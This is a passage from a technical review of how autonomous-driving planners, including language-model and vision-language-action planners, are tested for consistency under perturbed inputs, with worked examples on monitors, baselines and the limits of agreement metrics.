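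DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters) changed its answers less often than Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Qwen 3.0 behaved much like DeepSeek, and Dolphin 3.0 much like Llama. Shuffling the details had a drastic effect, with or without noise in the numbers. This is the clearest evidence of a fault, because a shuffled description contains the same information, whereas leaving out the other vehicles' speeds gives a model a reason to act differently. Giving Llama examples of earlier decisions made it more consistent under every type of disturbance.

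Testing every combination by hand would take too long, so Chakraborty and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing*, in which a search program looks for conditions that make a system fail. The program could choose between a cautious and a faster driving style, remove the examples, add noise, shuffle the details and leave out any of the four kinds of sensor data, as long as one remained. This gives 2 × 2³ × 15, or 240, combinations.

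The program arranges the combinations in a tree, where each branch adds one change. At each new combination, it collects five decisions from the model and scores how varied they are. The reward for a branch is the increase in that score, and the search returns more often to branches with high rewards. For 20 highway situations, the researchers compared a search of the whole tree with two shorter searches of about 60 combinations each. The table shows how often the five decisions included at least three different actions.

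| Search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 60% | 52% | 24% |
| About 60 combinations, up to seven changes deep | 63% | 51% | 20% |
| About 60 combinations, up to five changes deep | 61% | 49% | 20% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the shorter searches describe a model about as well as the full one. The figures support that, but they also cast doubt on whether the search targets the combinations that confuse a model. If it did, those combinations should make up a clearly larger share of the 60 it visited than of the whole tree. The shares are about the same, as would be expected if the 60 had been picked at random.

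Variation among answers is also different from disagreement with the original run. In one situation, Llama chose to accelerate all five times under one combination and to slow down all five times under another. Both combinations score zero for variety, although the actions are opposite. The first combination also included a request to drive faster, which may explain part of the difference. In the same situation, shuffling the details turned mixed answers into five decisions to slow down, but removing the lane information as well made the answers almost as varied as possible. A disturbance can therefore make a model more consistent, and adding a second one can reverse the effect.

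The researchers also let Qwen drive for ten episodes using descriptions chosen from these searches. Driving rewards were similar whether the descriptions were expected to produce varied or uniform decisions. Choosing descriptions by the reward expected from the next action had a clearer effect, but even those expected to do well sometimes led to crashes at high speed. Twenty situations may be too few to cover those the vehicle encountered in these episodes. Still, the result gives little reason to use inconsistency at one step to predict how a drive will end.

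### Comparing two versions of a planner

The 2025 study by Yousefizadeh and colleagues tests software updates with a program called CoCoMagic, which searches for disturbances that two versions of the same planner respond to differently. Each test involves four drives, because each version drives both the original scenario and the changed one.

The program uses metamorphic relations, and in the main experiment these require the planner to slow down, for example when a pedestrian appears or rain begins, so strict agreement would break them. Let E be the amount by which one version breaks the relation, with negative values set to zero. The program looks for scenarios with a large value of

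|E_new − E_old|.

This formula is suitable for checking an update, but it hides any fault that both versions share. If each breaks the relation by 3.0, the difference is zero, the same as for two versions that drive perfectly. Because the formula takes the absolute value, an improvement and a deterioration can also get the same score, so an engineer has to look at the individual drives to tell them apart.

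The search keeps a group of scenarios and a group of changes, and scores each member by its best result when paired with a member of the other group. A promising scenario therefore survives even if most of the changes tried on it do nothing. The researchers ran this search in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, and on a version they had retrained on new data. In one test, the change added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original InterFuser slowed down and stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version passed close to the pedestrian without slowing enough.

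Each method ran ten times, with 500 simulations per run. The average difference between the two versions was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm, which changed scenarios and disturbances together. CoCoMagic also found more distinct cases, except that the genetic algorithm found more when the researchers accepted milder differences and counted only cases that were very unlike one another.

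Making the tests more realistic led to fewer and milder failures. Yousefizadeh and colleagues collected about 800 situations from ordinary simulated drives, then started the search from these and penalised departures from them. The failures it found were 47% closer to the collected situations, but there were 34% fewer of them and the average difference fell from 1.41 to 0.91. Failures in familiar traffic may still matter more to a developer.

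To help engineers find the cause, CoCoMagic summarises its results in up to 30 rules. In one rule, the retrained version did moderately better when the vehicles on the left travelled at fairly steady speeds and stationary obstacles were straight ahead or to the right. Four industry experts rated ten of the rules, giving average scores of 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. The rules describe conditions that go together with a difference, so engineers would still need to vary those conditions separately to establish a cause.

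Six other relations are closer to strict agreement because they require the steering to stay the same. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that the search performed consistently on these too. Some of the relations are questionable. One requires the steering around an obstacle to stay the same when the vehicle's own speed changes. Doubling the speed quadruples how far a vehicle moves sideways when the same steering angle is held for the same time, according to the formula used earlier for sideways drift, so a good planner may need to steer differently.

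The broken relations were more convincing in an earlier study, in which Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested a single version of InterFuser in 2024. Experts judged that most of those broken relations were real safety risks.

### Repeating the original run

Two runs can also differ by chance. Planners and simulated traffic may make random choices, and a driving system that exchanges messages with a separate simulator may receive them at slightly different times. To attribute a difference to the disturbance, a tester needs to know how much the original run varies when repeated unchanged.

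This variation could be large in the language-model experiment, because Chakraborty and colleagues ran the models with a setting that allows random choices. Suppose a model decides to slow down 80% of the time and carry on 20%. Two identical requests would then produce different actions in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases. If shuffling the description gave an inconsistency rate of 35%, nearly all of it could be ordinary variation.

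Cheng and colleagues repeated each *Decictor* search ten times because simulated drives with Apollo vary. Repeating the searches makes the average number of failures more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the added cone caused a particular detour, since Apollo might sometimes take that path on the original road. Driving the original scenario several more times would test this directly.

A simple test compares one original run, the reference, with 19 undisturbed repeats and one disturbed run. If the disturbance has no effect, all 20 runs are equally likely to differ most from the reference, so the disturbed run has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. Several disturbed runs would give a better estimate of the size of the effect. The same comparison works for the first divergence, the agreement rate or the overlap between paths.

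Yousefizadeh and colleagues used a check that needed less computation. If the first simulation of a test broke the relation by more than 0.2, they ran the test twice more and took the median of the three results. Suppose random variation alone puts 10% of simulations above this limit. The median then stays above the limit only if at least one of the two extra runs does too, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This reduces the false alarm rate from 10% to 1.9%, or from 50 false alarms to about 10 in a search of 500 tests.

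The check also discards some real faults. If a planner fails to slow down for a pedestrian in 30% of runs, the first simulation detects the failure 30% of the time, and the extra runs confirm it in 51% of those cases, so the fault is both detected and confirmed only about 15% of the time. Taking the median usually discards as noise a failure that would endanger a pedestrian in nearly a third of these encounters. Reporting how often the failure occurs, both with and without the disturbance, would avoid this.

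Repeat runs are especially important after a search, because a search selects the most extreme results and some of those will be due to chance. The run in which the search found a case is therefore biased evidence. A tester can correct for this by judging the case only on new runs.

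## Tests on physical vehicles and checks made while driving

Simulators simplify the sensors, the steering and the road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) measured the effect by running driving systems in simulation, in two mixed set-ups and on a small physical vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied 72 disturbances to the sensor data of a full-sized Volkswagen Passat, most of them while the car drove itself along a public street.

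The street was 450 m long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that blocked part of the lane. The Passat kept to 20 km/h and ran one of two systems. The first was a neural network modelled on Nvidia's DAVE-2, which turns each camera image directly into a steering command. The second was Autoware Mini, a modular system that groups points measured by LiDAR (laser distance scanners) into objects and plans a path around them.

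A program on the car intercepted the sensor data, altered it and passed it on. It had 33 milliseconds for each camera image and 200 for each LiDAR scan. These limits ruled out the camera fog effect, which took 288 milliseconds, and a LiDAR snow simulation that took about 36 seconds per scan. For LiDAR weather, the researchers wrote a faster approximation that keeps a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. If α is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 m remain, but only 37% of those at 50 m.

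Not all of these disturbances were small. The camera effects came from a software library built for simulated tests and described in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025). The researchers set the strongest of the library's five levels just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene. The street drives started at that level and moved to weaker ones only after a failure.

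### Small average errors and sudden steering

Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues replayed a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and compared the steering for each altered image with the steering for the original. This part of the study therefore measures agreement between two runs. All but one of the camera disturbances changed the steering command by more than a sixth of a steering-wheel turn on at least one image, and 17 changed it by more than half a turn, but most of the average errors were low.

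These jumps are hard to see in an average over thousands of images. With altered white balance, the mean squared error was at most 0.03 radians squared, which is a typical difference of about 10 degrees at the steering wheel, but the largest difference was 61 degrees. One such jump in 3,840 images adds only 0.0003 to the mean squared error.

| Disturbance | Mean squared error, average of all levels | Largest steering-wheel change | Drive at the strongest level |
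|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 370° | Steering too unstable to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 170° | Completed |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Failed, steered too far in a turn |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | Collided after 96% of the route |
| White balance | 0.01 | 61° | Completed |

But the largest jump predicted failures on the road no better than the mean squared error did. Their rank correlations with failure were 0.55 and 0.56. One reason may be that neither measure reflects how long a difference lasts. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, 61 degrees at the steering wheel is about 4 degrees at the front wheels. Holding that angle for a second at 20 km/h moves the car about 40 cm sideways. If the difference lasts for only one image, a thirtieth of a second, the steering motor can hardly respond before the command changes back.

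The recorded test of the LiDAR system compared detected objects, which are the planner's input, and did not measure whether the planner's actions agreed. Randomly removing LiDAR points reduced detections by up to 35%, yet the car completed its drive. Adding noise only to the points on other vehicles reduced detections by at most about 5%, but the car collided at all three noise levels tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed parked vehicles disappearing and reappearing between scans, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. The program that added the noise also delayed the data by about 0.11 seconds, or 0.6 m of travel, but another disturbance with the same delay caused no failure.

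Some of the failures on the road may be due to chance, because the researchers made only about one drive for each combination of disturbance and level, or 119 drives in this part of the study. A collision at 96% of the route might not happen again on a repeat drive. In a later part of the study, the same steering network completed all three of its undisturbed drives, but a system that fails a quarter of its drives would still complete three out of three 42% of the time.

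The single drives also weaken one of the study's more striking results, that none of the five disturbances with the largest errors on recorded images were among the five that caused failures most often on the road. If each combination was driven only once, its failure rate is either 0% or 100%. More than 30 camera combinations would then tie for the highest failure rate, and any choice of five among them would be arbitrary.

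### Training on disturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the steering network on its original images plus one disturbed copy of each. They tested each version on three drives in each of four real adverse conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. The retrained network completed all 12 drives, and the original completed one.

That difference is far too large to be chance, and it is encouraging that artificial disturbances helped with real mud and glare. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, since the retrained network also steered more smoothly and kept closer to the reference path in ordinary conditions. A third network with the same amount of extra training on clear images would have separated the two effects. The researchers also trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons. They measured completed drives,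 so the result does not show that the retrained network's actions changed less when its input was disturbed.

### Why two physical drives never match

Two drives of a physical car can't start in exactly the same state, as two runs in a deterministic simulator can. The second drive begins a few centimetres away, under slightly different light and perhaps with different parked cars. Even if the car followed exactly the same line, its cameras would usually take their pictures from different places, because a car at 20 km/h moves 19 cm between images at 30 images a second. A steering network would then give slightly different angles in two undisturbed drives, so they would fail a test that required identical angles.

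The car's actions can also prevent the situation a test is meant to create. In *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put a Waymo vehicle through standard test-track procedures for emergency braking. In one type of test, a dummy pedestrian was meant to step out from behind parked vehicles. The Waymo system detected the dummy before it moved and slowed down early, so the emergency never arose. The testers had to hide the dummy behind larger vehicles, such as trucks.

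Even simulated drives can vary, as those with Apollo did. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) ran each test five times because the CARLA simulator could produce different sensor data for the same state. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) defines repeatability as reaching similar rather than identical outcomes in several trials. In *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues plan separate tests of repeatability and robustness for vehicle approval, and argue that AI systems can only be validated statistically.

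Testers can therefore use physical drives to find out whether a disturbance makes collisions or wide turns more common, provided they repeat the undisturbed drive often enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues used three undisturbed drives to define a reference region and measured how far each disturbed drive strayed from it. The completed camera drives strayed by 0.35 to 1.29 m on average. In the later undisturbed drives, on a longer route, the same network strayed by an average of 1.18 m. The routes and days differ, but ordinary variation could account for much of the deviation in the disturbed drives.

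### Two inputs at the same instant

Testers can avoid differences in conditions between drives by comparing two inputs within one drive. The car takes one image and makes an altered copy, and the planner processes both. Only one of the two outputs controls the car. The position, traffic and light are identical, so if the planner has no randomness, any difference between the outputs must come from the alteration.

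This makes it possible to test strict agreement under sensor disturbances on a physical car. If the two outputs match at every step, the altered images would have led to the same drive, as long as creating them adds no delay. After the first difference, the comparison cannot show where the car would have gone or whether the planner would have corrected itself, which is also a limit of open-loop replay.

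The comparison would also have been useful on the Passat, where the unaltered images were available throughout. Running a second copy of the network on those images could have shown when the disturbance was changing the steering in the seconds before each failure.

### How MarMot raises an alarm

MarMot, which Ayerdi and colleagues presented in 2023, warns of failures during driving by comparing the steering for each camera image with the steering for an altered copy. It applies one of five metamorphic relations to each image. Four require almost the same steering after MarMot darkens the image, adds noise, blurs it or increases its contrast. (The setting described for contrast gives every pixel the same colour saturation rather than increasing contrast.) The fifth mirrors the image and requires the opposite steering angle.

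The score for each image is the difference between the expected and actual steering. The monitor adds up the last ten scores, weighting the most recent by 1, the one before by 1/2, and so on down to 1/10. It raises an alarm when this total is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps.

Suppose the highest normal total was 10 degrees, which puts the alarm threshold at 11. A 10-degree difference on one image raises the total to 10 and causes no alarm if the other images agree. A steady 4-degree difference pushes the total past the threshold after nine images, or 0.9 seconds at ten images a second. The monitor is therefore better at detecting lasting disagreement than sudden jumps like those found on the Passat.

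### What MarMot detected

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on recordings from a LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits at up to 0.4 m/s. Some recordings had image filters such as fog or blur, and others had physical changes such as covered lines, a torch beam or an obstacle. In a third group, the rover used a faulty network, such as one trained with random steering labels. Every recording ended with the rover leaving the track, and an alarm at any time before then counted as a detection. The table gives the share detected on each circuit.

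| Change to the image | False alarms on normal laps | Image filters | Physical changes | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 0%, 0% | 15%, 33% | 33%, 33% | 83%, 83% |
| Contrast | 0%, 0% | 6%, 4% | 22%, 33% | 77%, 77% |
| Noise | 0%, 0% | 6%, 8% | 22%, 0% | 83%, 83% |
| Blur | 0%, 0% | 4%, 12% | 0%, 22% | 83%, 83% |
| Mirrored | 0%, 10% | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |

The four relations that require agreement detected faulty networks well but missed most of the filters and physical changes. In fog, the monitor has no clear image, so it compares a foggy image with a darker foggy one. This comparison shows whether a further change would affect the steering, but not how the fog has already affected it.

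On each circuit, darkening, noise and blur each missed 5 of the 30 recordings of faulty networks, and there were five recordings of each kind of fault. One kind of fault may have produced networks whose steering hardly depended on the image. Darkening the image barely changes such a network's steering, so the fault goes undetected, but mirroring the image reveals it unless the network steers straight ahead.

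On the first circuit, the mirrored comparison raised an alarm in 35% of the filtered runs that left the track and in 50% of the runs with milder filters that stayed on it. The safe runs may have allowed more time for an alarm because they covered a whole lap, whereas the rover usually left the track within about seven seconds of a strong filter starting. The comparison worked much better on the second circuit, with alarms in 65% of the failed runs and 8% of the safe ones.

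Ayerdi and colleagues also used recordings from a simulated car with DAVE-2. In these, the contrast relation detected 88% of departures caused by faulty networks, compared with 43% for mirroring. In simulated bad weather, mirroring was the best relation, detecting 54% of departures, but a version of SelfOracle detected all of them. SelfOracle uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning, rather than comparing actions. On the rover, the same version detected only about 10% of the runs with filters or physical changes, so no monitor was best on both systems.

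All the detection rates come from replaying recordings. On the moving rover, the researchers measured only computing time. Four of the relations were fast enough for ten images a second, but adding noise was too slow, at 0.17 seconds per image. The alarms did not make the rover slow down. Detection fell considerably for filters and physical changes if the alarm had to come one or two seconds before the rover left the track, but for faulty networks even a four-second requirement made almost no difference.

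### Other monitors and later methods

Lambertenghi and colleagues mention another monitor, by Luan, Gu and Wan (2023), that also compares a planner's outputs under controlled changes to its input. *AD²* (2026) instead looks for deliberate attacks by checking whether images from overlapping cameras and successive time steps are consistent. It can therefore warn of a suspicious image even if the planner's action is unaffected.

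*Centaur* (2025) used a measure of the planner's uncertainty to identify 62.8% of the recorded situations in which the plan scored zero for driving quality. Identifying more failures lowered the backup system's score because its substitute paths were so cautious. The same trade-off would apply to a monitor that compares actions if each alarm slowed the car.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts the driving model to disturbed inputs while it runs. It reports average recovery rates under severe noise of 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions across six models, mostly on recorded drives. Adaptation also gives the planner a form of memory, so a live comparison would again need a separate copy of the planner for the altered images.

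## Planners that pass although their action is wrong

When a planner takes the same actions in the original and perturbed runs, its actions in the perturbed run are right only if they were right in the original and the disturbance did not change the correct action. If the correct action stayed the same but the planner made mistakes in the original run, it repeats all of them in the perturbed run.

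An agreement rate below 100% also limits how much a disturbance can change a planner's accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate the planner was. Suppose the disturbance doesn't change which action is correct at each step, the planner acts correctly at 90% of the steps in the original run, and the agreement rate is 95%. The planner is then correct at between 85% and 95% of the steps in the perturbed run, since the changed actions could all be new mistakes or all be corrections. If it had been correct at only 60% of the steps in the original run, the range would be 55% to 65%.

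### A planner that always keeps its speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead. A planner that always keeps its speed hits the pedestrian 2.2 seconds later. If the tester darkens the camera images, the planner chooses the same action at every step and hits the pedestrian again, so its agreement rate is 100%.

Another planner brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it detects the pedestrian. Detection takes a tenth of a second longer in the dark, so the car stops after about 17.5 m in the perturbed run, compared with 16 m in the original. Both times it stops at least 12 m short of the pedestrian. This planner still fails the strict agreement test, which the planner that causes a collision passes.

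The constant-speed planner would still pass a harder test because it chooses the same action in every state. It has a certificate for disturbances of any size, and its runs would agree exactly over a drive of any length.

Such a planner can also score reasonably well on other measures. In 2024, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by Li, Yu and colleagues included one as a baseline on nuScenes. It continued straight ahead at the current speed, and its planned positions were on average 0.83 m from the human driver's. The averages for UniAD and VAD, two camera-based end-to-end systems, were 1.03 m and 1.25 m when they had no direct information about the car's own motion. The baseline did well mainly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually correct.

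Li and colleagues also built Ego-MLP, a small neural network that receives the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command, but no images. The table compares it with versions of UniAD and VAD that also receive data on the car's motion.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Paths that cross a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
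| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP matched the leading systems on distance and collisions, the usual open-loop measures of the time. It uses no camera images, so its decisions would also have agreed perfectly with and without fog, darkness or a covered lens. A developer who relied on both kinds of test would have had good results from each, and neither would have shown that the planner does not respond to its surroundings.

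Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure because the other two measures hardly penalise a path that runs off the road. It shows a weakness in Ego-MLP, but a planner that barely moves can score well on it. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, its planned paths became almost stationary and crossed kerbs half as often.

VAD uses its cameras, but less than its design suggests. With blank images it detected nothing, yet its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. The plans with and without images were therefore at most 0.83 m apart on average. Collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras contributed something. Halving the speed reading raised the average distance much more, to 3.19 m. Testers should therefore disturb every input a planner receives, since a planner that stays steady under camera disturbances may only be relying on another input.

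### Steady plans with a pedestrian in the way

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in six newer driving models. They took real camera frames that showed a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited copies of each. In one copy they erased the pedestrian and filled in the background, and in the other they darkened the scene to look like night. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original frames, in 8.5% of the erased ones and in 89.9% of the dark ones.

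*Specificity* measures whether a model ignores a pedestrian who doesn't matter. It covers the frames in which the plan made without the pedestrian stays at least 1 m from where the pedestrian really walked, so no reaction is necessary. If D is the average distance between the plans with and without the pedestrian over the next 2.5 seconds, then

specificity = exp(−D / 0.5 m).

Identical plans score 1, and plans half a metre apart score 0.37.

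*Hazard sensitivity* covers the frames in which the plan made without the pedestrian comes within 1 m of the pedestrian's position, so a reaction is necessary. It averages four improvements in the plan when the pedestrian is visible: avoiding a collision, leaving more room at the closest point, taking longer to come within 1 m, and keeping a larger average distance. For example, suppose the plan made without the pedestrian comes within 1 m after 1.5 seconds and then hits the pedestrian. With the pedestrian visible, the plan stays more than 1 m away throughout, and the average distance increases by 1 m. The four improvements are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.76, so the score is 0.79.

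A model that is blind to pedestrians scores 1 for specificity and 0 for hazard sensitivity. The table gives results for 236 nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. Alpamayo-1.5 could use 170 of them.

| Model | Planned distance, relative to human | Specificity | Hazard sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
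| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Human driver | 1.00 | – | 0.57 |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models. Alpamayo-1.5 is a later version of the model that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested in fog. According to Yang and colleagues, both models plan steadily but do not respond to hazards. Their specificity scores correspond to shifts of about 14 cm and 9 cm, although AutoVLA's score is slightly below the study's reference value of 0.8. Both models planned to drive about as far as the human driver did, whether or not someone was in the way. With the speed input set to 8 m/s, AutoVLA's plan hit the pedestrian in 32.1% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and in 29.8% when the pedestrian was erased. Alpamayo-1.5's plan did so in 11.2% of cases under both conditions.

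A larger set of 246 NAVSIM scenes gave similar results. Yang and colleagues ran each scene at its recorded speed and again with speed inputs of 4 and 8 m/s, giving 4,428 combinations of model, scene and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's position. Including the pedestrian both shifted the plan by at least 0.5 m and increased its distance from the pedestrian by at least 0.5 m in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). The required shift is small, since braking by an extra 0.5 m/s² would move the plan that far on average.

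The real car was standing still in most of these scenes, so a speed input of 8 m/s contradicts the successive images, and a model that reads several images might respond oddly. But tests with the recorded speeds gave much the same result, with one avoidance in 53 cases. A more serious limitation is that the test was open-loop, because a model that plans to keep driving might still brake in its next plan, when the pedestrian is closer.

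AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 would not necessarily pass every agreement test. The night edit moved AutoVLA's plan more than twice as far as erasing the pedestrian did, and Alpamayo-1.5's plan four times as far. Both might well fail a strict test in which the disturbance is darkness, but pass one in which it is a pedestrian who requires no reaction.

Steadiness may still have some value. Of the five measures in the study, specificity in Boston correlated most strongly with how often each model kept clear of pedestrians in the Singapore scenes from NAVSIM (rank correlation 0.83). Yang and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only six models.

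### Driving into a blocked gap every time

In closed-loop drives, a planner can react late. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran such drives in CARLA with a 1.84 m wide vehicle and two parked cars that left a gap of 0 to 3.64 m. They tested 12 gaps and classed the four narrowest, from 2.07 m down to fully closed, as blocked, because the vehicle also needs room for its mirrors and a safety margin. Each driving agent attempted every gap with three random traffic seeds, so each agent had 12 blocked runs.

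They scored the agents' decisions by *decision accuracy*,

½ × (share of passable cases driven without contact + share of blocked cases in which the agent stops).

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. An agent that never changes its decision therefore cannot get a high score, although it can under strict agreement. The last two columns of the table average the parked-car test with two tests of turning left across oncoming traffic, where "blocked" means the gap between cars is too short.

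| Agent | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score in blocked runs | Average driving score | Average decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first version) | 3 | 44.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

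SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, even when the parked cars closed the road completely, and they made this error with every seed. Comparing the decision to go or stop between any two of these runs would therefore have shown perfect agreement. Twelve runs cannot rule out an occasional stop, because an agent that stops 22% of the time has a 5% chance of never stopping in 12 independent runs.

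Bulat and colleagues ran the same gap and seed five times. The runs matched until a collision and then diverged, with driving scores of either 53.7 or 32.2. A tester who compared whole drives could therefore find that two runs disagree even though the same mistake led to the collision in both.

The driving score doesn't reliably detect the mistake either, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other offences. An agent that stops halfway scores 50, while one that drives on, collides and completes the route scores 60, because the collision multiplies its score by 0.6. SimLingo had the highest score in the blocked runs and BridgeDrive the lowest, although neither ever stopped. BridgeDrive also had a higher average driving score than TF++, which stopped every time.

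Decision accuracy depends on the safety margins used to classify a situation as passable or blocked. When the researchers varied these margins, the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest, but the order in between changed.

### Stated, planned and driven decisions

Some models also state their decision in words, so the test result can depend on which output the tester compares. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) measured how often a model's words, its planned path and the path it then drives disagree. Each three-second path was classed as "stop" if it ended below 0.5 m/s, as "slow down" or "accelerate" if the speed changed by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as "keep speed". The paper also grouped these decisions into yielding (stopping or slowing down) and not yielding.

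| Model | Decisions compared | Stated and planned differ | Stated and driven differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | Four speed decisions | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| MindDrive | Yield or not | 19.8% | 59.9% |
| Commit2Drive | Four speed decisions | 1.8% | 52.4% |
| Commit2Drive | Yield or not | 0.8% | 39.8% |

The 83.5% for MindDrive may overstate the problem. The model can output a decision to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and the study counts all three as "keep speed". If the model outputs "moderate" and the car then accelerates from 2 m/s to a moderate speed, the study records a contradiction. The yield figure is less sensitive to this wording. MindDrive's training data also contributed to the contradictions, since its speed labels matched what the expert driver did next in only 40% of frames.

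Even so, the difference can matter. In one simulated drive, MindDrive's stated decision in five successive frames was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, while its planned path had the car accelerating. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames. A tester who compared only the stated decisions would have recorded "keep speed" five times and missed the acceleration.

A test that compares stated decisions can also make the opposite error and fail a planner whose action barely changes. MindDrive's stated decision selects one of seven candidate paths, but in 86% of frames all seven amounted to the same decision. In those frames, a disturbance could change the stated decision with almost no effect on what the car does.

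Zhang and colleagues' model, Commit2Drive, learns to plan a path that matches its stated decision. On ten test routes, the planned path almost always matched the decision, but the car replans continually, so its actual driving still differed from the stated decision in about half of the frames. The same decision can also lead to different driving, because "accelerate" covers many speeds.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared stated directions with planned paths. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly fewer than expected by chance. However, the end of the path is a crude measure, because a car that moves left around a parked lorry on a road that bends right may finish on the right. Alpamayo's statements include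 small movements of this kind.

Manalu and colleagues also help to answer a question from the fog study, whether the reason Alpamayo R1 states influences its path. When they replaced the stated decision with a contradictory one, the path moved 0.48 m further on average than when they reworded it. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.24 m. Since the stated reason has only a modest influence, agreement tests should compare the commands or paths that move the car and treat the words as additional information.

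### Checking the original run first

The most direct remedy is to confirm that the original run is right before disturbing it. Cheng and colleagues did this for the six starting scenarios of *Decictor*, but every author had to agree on each one, which would take too much work for thousands of scenarios.

Using an expert planner as the reference would take less effort but is not always safe. In another of Bulat and colleagues' tests, a vending machine stood partly in the lane and always left a gap of at least 2.32 m. The rule-based expert hit it in all 36 runs. So did SimLingo and two agents trained on the expert's demonstrations, TFv6 and BridgeDrive. These three planners would have passed a comparison with the expert despite colliding. Measuring the gap and checking for contact is more reliable, but works only where such a simple rule defines the right action.

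Testers who discard scenarios with a faulty original run should report how many they discarded. Suppose a planner makes a mistake in 30 of 100 original runs, and 63 of the remaining 70 pass the agreement test. The pass rate is 90%, but the planner drove correctly both times in only 63 of the 100 scenarios.

Checking the original run also cannot show why the planner was right. On an empty straight road, the constant-speed planner acts correctly in both runs. If most scenarios are like this, it will still get a good result.

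### Tests in which the action should change

A tester can expose a planner that ignores its surroundings by adding pairs of runs that require different actions, such as the same road with and without a pedestrian, or the same gap when it is passable and when it is blocked. The planner passes a pair only if it acts correctly in both runs. The constant-speed planner therefore fails every pair, however high its agreement score.

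A test that only required the plan to change would be too weak. Yang and colleagues found 121 cases at the recorded speeds in which erasing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre, and by more than the night edit did. With the pedestrian visible, the plan was farther from that person in 43 of these cases and closer in 42. SimLingo's plan moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. The test must therefore specify the direction of the change, as Yousefizadeh and colleagues do when they require a car to slow down for a pedestrian.

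These pairs are also harder to collect than ordinary agreement tests, because most recorded frames require no reaction. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 40 frames are enough to rank the six models reliably by specificity. Establishing that a model responds to hazards at all could take 57 to 1,326 frames. If the images are edited, a model may also react to traces of the editing. Pasting patches of artificial background onto empty road moved the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did. A simulator can remove a pedestrian without leaving traces, but its images are less realistic.

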